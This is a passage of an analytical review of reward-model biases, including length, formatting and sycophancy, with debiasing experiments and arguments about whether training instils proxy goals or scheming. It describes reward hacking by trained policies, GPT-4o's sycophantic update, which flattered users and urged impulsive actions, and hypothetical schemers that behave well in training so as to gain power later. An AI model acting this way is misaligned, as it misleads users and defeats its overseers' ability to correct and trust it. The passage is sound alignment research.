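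Random pairing probably penalises length by accident, though Singhal and colleagues say it doesn't target length. Preferred answers tend to be longer, and the new pairs use them as losers, so the shorter answer should win slightly more than half of these pairs. The network can also use a new cue, relevance to the prompt, to predict every added label. Its accuracy on the original pairs hardly improved, rising one point on WebGPT, 2.6 on Stack and not at all on RLCD. Direct evidence against length is therefore a better explanation for the effect of random pairing than an improved ability to detect quality.

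Balancing had a less consistent effect on policies. On WebGPT, answers averaged 139 tokens instead of 230, and simulated judges liked them about as much. On RLCD, answers grew from 94 tokens to 112 and won only 44% of comparisons with the ordinary policy's answers, even though the reward model's correlation with length had fallen. Balancing worked best on Stack, where answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before reinforcement learning, and won 57% of comparisons.

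### Retraining against a cue, and going too far

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct reward models' bias toward five cues with counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given cue, had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected answer, and kept that answer labelled as rejected. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people chose the version with more of the cue fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

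The average combines improvements on some cues with declines on others. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the training, the reward models already favoured structure about as much as people did, and sycophancy slightly less, so the training overcorrected.

The new pairs make this likely because the answer with the cue is always the worse one, so a reward model that treats the cue as a fault fits the labels as well as one that ignores it. To teach the model to ignore the cue, some pairs would need to have the cue in the better answer. The improvement for length may have been small because Bharadwaj and colleagues mixed in ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, whose voters favour long answers.

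Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, add training pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content, so the reward model can't use length to tell them apart. They also look for preferences that depend on length. When a reward model scores answer A above answer B, they rewrite each at other lengths with the same meaning, and call the pair biased if more than half of the rewrites reverse the preference. They then train the model to score B above a version of A cut to B's length. This last step risks creating wrong labels, because a reversal shows only that the reward model was using length, and the labeler may have chosen A for its content.

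Careful selection of ordinary training data may not remove a preference for length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompts with their preferred answers average 623 tokens in the Skywork collection, compared with 707 for prompts with rejected answers. Li, Cheng and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on this collection, and its scores still correlated with length at 0.53 on RM-Bench.

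Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself leads reward models to learn such simple patterns. Their figures don't establish this, because a few very long rejected answers could raise the average length of rejected answers even if the longer answer won most pairs, and RM-Bench's short answers are summaries that leave out content. Bharadwaj and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, since their reward models were also trained on Skywork data and preferred padded versions that most people rejected. Curating the data evidently doesn't determine how a reward model will treat every kind of extra length.

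Li and colleagues' remedy bears on availability. During training, a small classifier learns to predict from the reward model's internal states which answer is longer, and an added loss term trains the reward model to make this prediction harder. If reward models rely on length because it is easy to read from their internal states, the correlation should fall substantially when length becomes hard to read. It fell only to 0.47, which would count against availability if length had become unreadable. But they don't report how well a newly trained classifier could still predict which answer is longer.

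### Planting a cue at a known rate

Li and colleagues ran the best controlled test of predictivity in another experiment. They added the sentence "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in the HelpSteer3 preference data. The preferred answer received the sentence in 30%, 50% or 70% of these pairs. They then tested ordinary reward models on clean pairs, and again after adding the sentence to every rejected answer. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

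| How often the sentence marked the preferred answer | 20% of pairs altered | 40% altered | 80% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +5.5 | +2.9 | +8.4 |
| 50% | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| 70% | −2.1 | −1.8 | −6.7 |

The reward models learned to give answers with the sentence lower scores when it usually accompanied the worse answer, and higher scores when it usually accompanied the better one. When the sentence did not indicate which answer was better, it had almost no effect on the scores.

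Because the sentence was planted at random, its best weight is known to be log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 when it appears in the preferred answer 70% of the time, and −0.85 when it does so 30% of the time. Suppose a reward model is right on 86% of clean pairs, and its margins are normally distributed and well calibrated. The margins then have a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 2.16. Moving them all down by 0.85 would lower accuracy by about 11 points, and moving them up by 0.85 would raise it by about 7. The corresponding losses in the real reward models were 1.8 to 6.7 points, and the gains were 2.9 to 8.4.

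There is no sign of excess reliance on the sentence here, although a one-line program can detect it and a language model surely recognises it. This is evidence against any theory that simple or easily read cues always get more weight than they deserve. The evidence is limited because the table has no error bars and the gains don't rise steadily with the share of altered pairs. The sentence is also an odd opening for many prompts. Length and formatting, unlike the sentence, run through the whole answer, which may affect how much weight the network gives them.

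A small share of biased pairs seems to be enough to give a reward model a strong preference for formatting. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that adding less than 1% of biased pairs to a debiased dataset gave reward models a substantial format bias, which policies then exploited. Li and colleagues followed its procedure with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They added pairs in which an answer with bold text beat the same answer without it (0.7% of the data) and similar pairs for lists (1.4%). The trained reward model preferred answers with bold text 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time.

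Every explanation predicts that the reward model will learn to prefer formatting, because the formatted answer always wins in the planted pairs. If the test pairs, like the planted ones, differ only in formatting, even a tiny bonus for bold text would decide them, so the win rate doesn't show how large the bonus is. The effect on policies is more informative, because a negligible bonus would change a policy very little.

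Removing the format-biased examples brought both rates back to about 50%, but lowered the average score on four RewardBench subsets from 84.5% to 78.4%. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the filtering. The planted pairs make up only about 2% of the data, so either the filter also removed many other pairs or something else caused the drop. *From Lists to Emojis* similarly warns that filtering discards a substantial part of the data.

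Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, planted biases to check how many an automatic search could recover. One language model proposes features that a reward model might favour, others rewrite answers to add or remove each feature, and another judges whether the change is an improvement. Features that the reward model favours but the judge rates poorly go into another round of variations.

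In Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, the search found a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. Labelers are very unlikely to have taught it this. The extra length doesn't seem to explain it either, because doubling words also lengthens an answer but lowered the score. So reward models probably don't learn every bias from features that predict preferred answers in the training data. Some biases may arise by accident when the network scores text unlike anything it was trained on.

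None of these studies varies a planted cue's complexity while keeping its predictivity fixed. Li and colleagues varied how often a sentence appeared and how often it marked the preferred answer, but they used the same sentence throughout. Their two formatting cues appeared at different rates, so the small difference between bold text and lists can't be attributed to either cue's simplicity. An experimenter could easily extend their first design by marking answers with one fixed sentence, with any of 500 unrelated sentences, or with an even number of characters. Each cue would appear in 40% of pairs and mark the preferred answer in 70% of those. The best weight would be 0.85 in each case, so any difference in excess reliance would come from the cue itself.

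### Penalising length during policy training

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and subtract a penalty for length while training the policy. This shows what else the policy can do to raise its score, but it shows little about how the reward model came to favour certain cues, because the reward model isn't retrained.

When Singhal and colleagues penalised length, the reward didn't rise on WebGPT or Stack, so training failed. This is unsurprising on WebGPT, where nearly all of the gain in reward without the penalty had come from longer answers. On RLCD, training succeeded and the answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, but they won only 44% of comparisons with the unpenalised policy's answers.

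Lamparth and colleagues found that a policy can also move to another cue. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with group relative policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100},$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. They used penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

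| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | unchanged | unchanged |

With a penalty, the policy became more confident as it became less accurate, and its confidence predicted less well whether it was right. Confidence and accuracy did not change from before training when there was no penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change.

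Lamparth and colleagues use the term "bias substitution" for cases where correcting one spurious cue makes the policy rely more on another and true quality doesn't improve. They distinguish it from overcorrection, in which quality falls without any such shift. Their explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models treat the lack of hedging as confidence and reward it.

The experiment shows that the penalty caused the changes, but not that the reward model's preference for confident answers did. Hedges take up tokens, so removing them would reduce the penalty even if the reward model scored confident and hedged answers equally. In the planets example, cutting "I think" from "Jupiter, I think" saves two words. A further run could use a reward model that no longer favours confident answers. If confidence still rose, the penalty would be enough to explain it. The shorter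 answers might also have been less accurate because they left out something useful.

A length penalty also does not push the policy towards every cue associated with short answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After controlling for the model and the prompt, they found that replies taking the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter. They found no significant change in sycophancy in the training experiment, even though a length penalty might favour these shorter replies.

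### Why a fixed test set cannot detect substitution

Reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of answers, mostly written by other models. What a policy does depends on which answers it can easily produce. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of length and confidence, with weights $w_L$ and $w_C$, and that the two are jointly normal in the starting policy's answers. Training then moves the average confidence by

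$$\frac{\Sigma_{CC}\,w_C + \Sigma_{CL}\,w_L}{\beta},$$

where $\Sigma_{CC}$ is the variance of confidence and $\Sigma_{CL}$ is its covariance with length. If a developer removes the bonus for length, so that $w_L$ becomes zero, average confidence changes by $-\Sigma_{CL}w_L/\beta$. Take $w_L = 0.5$, $\beta = 1$ and a covariance of −0.4, meaning that this policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident. Confidence then rises by 0.2. With a covariance of +0.4, it falls by 0.2. The reward model is the same in both cases and so is its score on any fixed test set, because the covariance belongs to the policy.

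Lamparth and colleagues prove a stronger result by constructing four starting policies for which the same correction to the same reward model has four different outcomes: success, success with some substitution, harmful substitution, and overcorrection. Every statistic from the fixed test set is identical in the four cases, even if the test includes the true quality of each answer, so more test questions of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them.

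Some practical evidence suggests that the starting policy matters. When Li and colleagues applied the same small length penalty to two starting models, average accuracy over nine benchmarks fell by 1.5 points for one and rose by 0.9 for the other, relative to each model's baseline. Lamparth and colleagues retested the length calibration that Huang and colleagues had evaluated on RewardBench, using each reward model to choose the best of several answers from a policy. Across all AlpacaEval answers, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the correlation was negative afterwards for all four newer reward models, and for three of them it was stronger than before. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of the reward models.

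To detect substitution, researchers have to train models or select answers with both the original and the corrected reward, then compare true quality and other cues in the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different starting policies. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to rule out substitution. Even a full comparison covers only the cues that researchers thought to measure. It also needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and the difficulty of getting one for open-ended answers is the original problem.

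*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the final layer of a trained reward model, to reduce its dependence on whichever cues most affect its scores in a new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, compared with 56.8% for a method that retrains the model. In these comparisons the wrong answer always has the more elaborate style, so even an excessive penalty on style raises accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained policies using one of the edited reward models. Claude Sonnet 5, as judge, found less needless length and less sycophancy, at comparable quality. It was not asked about confidence, the cue that rose in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

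## From reward-model cues to claims about proxies in alignment training

Developers adjust a policy to raise its reward model's scores, so a cue that adds a little to every score can have a large effect on what the policy writes. Some researchers go further and argue that a trained system may come to pursue a simple proxy as a goal of its own, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How a small bonus becomes a habit

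Suppose that a reward model gives agreeable answers a bonus of $b$, and that agreement is unrelated to everything else it scores. With a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{disagree})} = e^{b/\beta}\,\frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{disagree})},$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ refers to the policy before reinforcement learning. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time, ties aside, which corresponds to a bonus of log(0.59/0.41) = 0.36. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of an agreeable answer rise by a factor of about 38. A policy that used to agree half the time will now agree 97% of the time.

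The reward model in this example relies on agreement exactly as much as its labels justify. The policy still agrees too often, because optimisation turns a modest preference into a near-certain choice. Optimisation can even make a feature more common when the reward model doesn't favour it on average. If the scores of agreeable answers vary more than those of other answers, more agreeable answers will be among the highest scorers, and the exponential gives those the most weight.

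Real training stops short of this optimum, and real cases are harder to diagnose. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that evidence of sycophancy increasing during RLHF is mostly observational, so it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or their interaction is responsible. It proposes forbidding any increase in agreement during training while otherwise keeping the policy as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce.

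### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues came closer to separating these causes for length. They found that only 2% of the gain in reward on WebGPT came from anything other than length, but this result is fragile because average length rose from 100 tokens to 230 and few 20-token bands contained answers from both before and after training. They therefore repeated the analysis with a drift penalty three times as strong, which held the WebGPT average to 120 tokens. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack (up from 53%) and 19% on RLCD (down from 27%). Length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD, although the total gain on WebGPT was only a quarter as large as before.

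Their length formula, which rewards only closeness to a target length, matched the learned reward model on Stack as well. The table adds two methods and gives each method's win rate against the starting model and average answer length in tokens.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
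| Length formula, no drift penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The twelve simulated annotators that judged the answers may favour long ones, but that can't fully explain the length formula's success. On RLCD, the policy trained on the length formula produced answers averaging 98 tokens and won 64% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 117 tokens and won only 52%. Training for length must have changed something besides length that the judges favoured.

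Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discourages repetitive padding, because the starting model rarely writes it, so the policy has to lengthen its answers with description. The 51% win rate on RLCD without the penalty fits this explanation. Rewarding length alone can therefore improve answers if the starting model can already write fuller ones. This complicates the claim that a bad proxy produces bad behaviour. It also means that a respectable win rate is poor evidence that a reward model has learned much about quality.

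The extra length often did not improve the answers. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training on WebGPT, the answers averaged 128 tokens, compared with 230 for the ordinary policy, and judges still preferred them in 49% of comparisons. Direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, also made answers longer, raising the average from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD.

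### Sycophancy and goblins in deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift. In an earlier post, which Willison quotes in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

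If users' ratings favour agreement, a reward model that learns accurately from them will favour it too, so none of this need involve a bias towards simple cues. OpenAI published no comparison between the reward signal and the ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the reward model also favoured agreement more than the ratings did. The case is better evidence about testing. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, but OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so an update tends to pass if it does what the ratings reward. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway.

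Mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, where a reward signal meant to identify good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. This personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many per response as in the other modes. A feedback loop during training had spread the habit to those modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company removed the signal and filtered its training data for creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

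The goblin case shows that a cue in a reward signal can shape behaviour well outside the setting the signal was designed for. The signal itself favoured creatures and the policy learned what was rewarded, so the case is not evidence that simplicity explains the behaviour.

### Arguments from simplicity to goals

Gradient descent trains both reward models and policies, so one could infer that the pressure that leads reward models to adopt simple proxies also acts on policies. Trained systems would then tend to pursue simple proxies for the goals their developers intended. The best-known arguments for this conclusion don't start from reward models, so experiments on reward models are relevant to them mainly as tests of whether training has the bias they assume.

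*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers learned systems that search for actions scoring well on an internal objective. Imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors, or it might learn to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues write the general problem as

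$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta E\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi E\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is the system's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ its behaviour, $O_{\text{base}}$ the objective that the developers reward and $O_{\text{mesa}}$ the internal one. Training compares settings of $\theta$ only by the behaviour they produce. Two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore earn the same reward.

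Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons why the internal objective might be a proxy. One is that a proxy may be simpler to describe. Far more wrong objectives than right ones fit the training data, so at least one wrong objective is probably shorter to state. A proxy may also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing in twenty years, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. Finally, pursuing the intended objective through a set of proxies requires everything needed to pursue the proxies, plus a model of how they relate to that objective. A system may therefore become good at pursuing proxies first and become properly aligned later, if at all.

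The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith applies a similar argument to scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), for example, a model trained to collect gold coins within ten minutes might learn the goal of collecting as many coins as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward, and training might select the longer-term one because it is in some sense simpler. Many other long-term goals would also motivate scheming, so training could select from many simple ones.

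Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when written in a language such as Python from the number of parameters the network uses. He finds the argument more convincing for parameters, because a goal that uses fewer of them leaves more for other work that earns reward. But he doubts that the saving is large. Any capable model needs the concept of honesty to understand the world, whether or not it aims to be honest, so the only extra parameters needed are those that make the concept guide behaviour. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, a 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the simplest scheming goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

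### Which goals count as simple

The choice of notion affects the prediction as well as the size of the effect. Carlsmith observes that if training selected very strongly for simple goals and the path of training didn't matter, a model trained on gold coins might end up wanting to maximise hydrogen, supposing that this happened to be the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of such predictions. For the same task, the notions that earlier sections applied to reward models would favour quite different goals:

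| Meaning of "simple" | Goal it would favour after training on gold coins |
|---|---|
| Short description, given full knowledge of the world | Possibly something unrelated to the task, such as hydrogen |
| Available to this pretrained network | Something the network already represents strongly and that varies with the reward, such as gold objects or following instructions |
| Learned first | Whatever raised the reward early, unless later training corrects it |
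| Insensitive to small edits | A goal that leads to similar behaviour in similar situations |

Availability has the most direct support from reward models, since Christian and colleagues found that models trained on identical preference data kept different values inherited from their base models. It is also the least alarming of the four notions for alignment training. A pretrained language model may represent "do what the user asked" very well, and training makes that concept relevant in almost every example. Carlsmith likewise says that if salience in training makes goals simpler, the intended goal benefits too. Whether it benefits more than rival goals would have to be measured for the network in question.

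Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute the whole approach in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short codes, then calling a goal simple only repeats that it is likely. They also cite evidence that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change. This bias should discourage scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour abruptly on noticing a subtle sign that it was free to act.

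That is roughly the sensitivity explanation of reward models' reliance on length. A bias against sensitive functions would have a bad effect on a reward model, making it more likely to count words, but a good effect on a policy, making it less likely to scheme. Neither prediction is very reliable, though, because for the pretrained network that Hahn and colleagues tested, sensitivity measured on raw text no longer predicted which tasks were hard. A sign that changes only a few words of the input may greatly change a pretrained model's internal state.

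Belrose and Pope mainly dispute the claim that schemers are likely because so many different goals lead to scheming. By the same reasoning, they say, networks should merely memorise their training data. There are 100 million addition problems with two numbers of up to four digits, and a network trained on 992 of them could answer the others in an astronomical number of ways, nearly all wrong. Trained networks nevertheless learn to add. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects training to produce a random function among those that fit the data, but a weaker reply to worries about proxies, because a proxy is usually a real pattern in the data. Longer answers do win more often on WebGPT, so a reward model that has learned this will be right more often than chance on new WebGPT pairs, and will go wrong only when the longer answer is not the better one.

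### A scorer's cue and an agent's goal

Saying that a reward model relies on length only describes how its scores vary with length, because a reward model doesn't choose actions. A policy does, but writing long answers may simply be a habit.

One way to tell a goal from a habit is to see whether the system reaches the same end by a new route. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that values the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. It cleans well in training, but once it has the chance, it scatters the dust and sweeps it up again. The experiments on length offered no comparable test, because a chatbot can lengthen an answer only by writing more. Their limited evidence suggests a habit. On RLCD, the length formula's target was 120 tokens. The policy averaged 98 tokens with the drift penalty and 163 without it, so it ended up further from the target when the penalty was removed.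 Because training cut answers off at 156 tokens, a policy that never stopped writing would still have scored 0.7 out of 1. The policy may have learned only to keep writing, although unstable training could produce the same result.

Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system need not be the system's goal. In their example, a language model proposes plans for a hospital operation and a classifier picks the one it rates least likely to end in a malpractice suit. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system will select ones that exploit the classifier's errors, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery, because nothing in the classifier's training would make such a plan score highest.

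Using a reward model to pick the best of many answers is the same arrangement, and the argument seems right in that case. A reward model that favours length will select padded answers, and choosing from more answers will produce stranger padding. Reinforcement learning is different because it changes the system that generates the answers. Over long tasks it could reward planning itself, and a policy that plans well might find ways to get a high score that its developers never considered. The hospital example doesn't rule this out, and experiments on single chatbot answers don't test it.

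### Ties, noise and poor judgement of quality

Arguments about goals usually assume that the competing goals fit the training data equally well. For example, doors and red things coincide in every training maze, and the two ways of wanting gold coins earn the same reward. A tiny advantage in simplicity could then decide between the goals. In preference data, length and quality do not fit equally well, since preferring the longer answer contradicts 44.3% of WebGPT's labels. In the earlier calculation, the reward model's rule saved 571 bits more than word counting over 19,600 pairs. At that rate, about 1,700 pairs would outweigh the 50-bit advantage that Carlsmith allows the simplest scheming goal.

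A large over-reliance on length therefore can't be the same effect as a slight preference between tied goals. The coloured-shapes experiment is a closer match, because every cue fitted the labels perfectly and the networks strongly preferred colour. But those networks had no pretraining, and they were classifying images rather than pursuing goals.

The arguments also differ in what they assume the network has learned. Much of a reward model's preference for length comes from its inability to detect better signs of quality. Comparison with the best predictor of equal accuracy suggests that this inability accounts for about 11 of the 20 points by which the WebGPT reward model's preference for length exceeds that of its labels, 7 of the 9 on Stack and 3 of the 10 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues likewise describe strong length bias as a symptom of reward models' failure to learn clear features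 from most of their training data. Noisy labels make those features harder to learn.

Carlsmith's schemer understands the intended goal, since it has to imitate a model that pursues it, so the question is why training would give it a different one. A bias that comes from failing to recognise quality should shrink as models get better at recognising it, and gives no reason to expect a model that can recognise quality to pursue a substitute. However, a policy that acquires a proxy while its judgement is poor may keep it after its judgement improves, if later training rarely penalises the proxy. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about the order of learning allows for this, but the reward-model experiments haven't followed any policy long enough to check.

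### A proxy can win without being the best predictor

A defender of the inference can accept all this and still claim, more modestly, that training can make a network follow a proxy when another available cue predicts the labels better. Hermann and colleagues demonstrated this with amplified cues in artificial data. Among reward models, the clearest case is padding. The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested tended to prefer padded responses, while most human raters rejected them. The training labels seem to explain little of that difference.

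This is enough to refute the assumption that a system trained on good labels will simply learn what the labels reward. It also matters in practice, even without a theory of goals, because a small bonus in the scores can produce a strong tendency in the policy. But the evidence shows only that reward models can rely too much on a cue, not that they always do. They showed no sign of excess reliance on the planted sentence "Yes, you are right.", and adding randomly paired answers to the training data reduced reliance on length to roughly what the best predictor of equal accuracy would show. Because the tendency depends so much on the cue and the data, it gives little basis for predicting which proxy, if any, a more capable agent would adopt as a goal.
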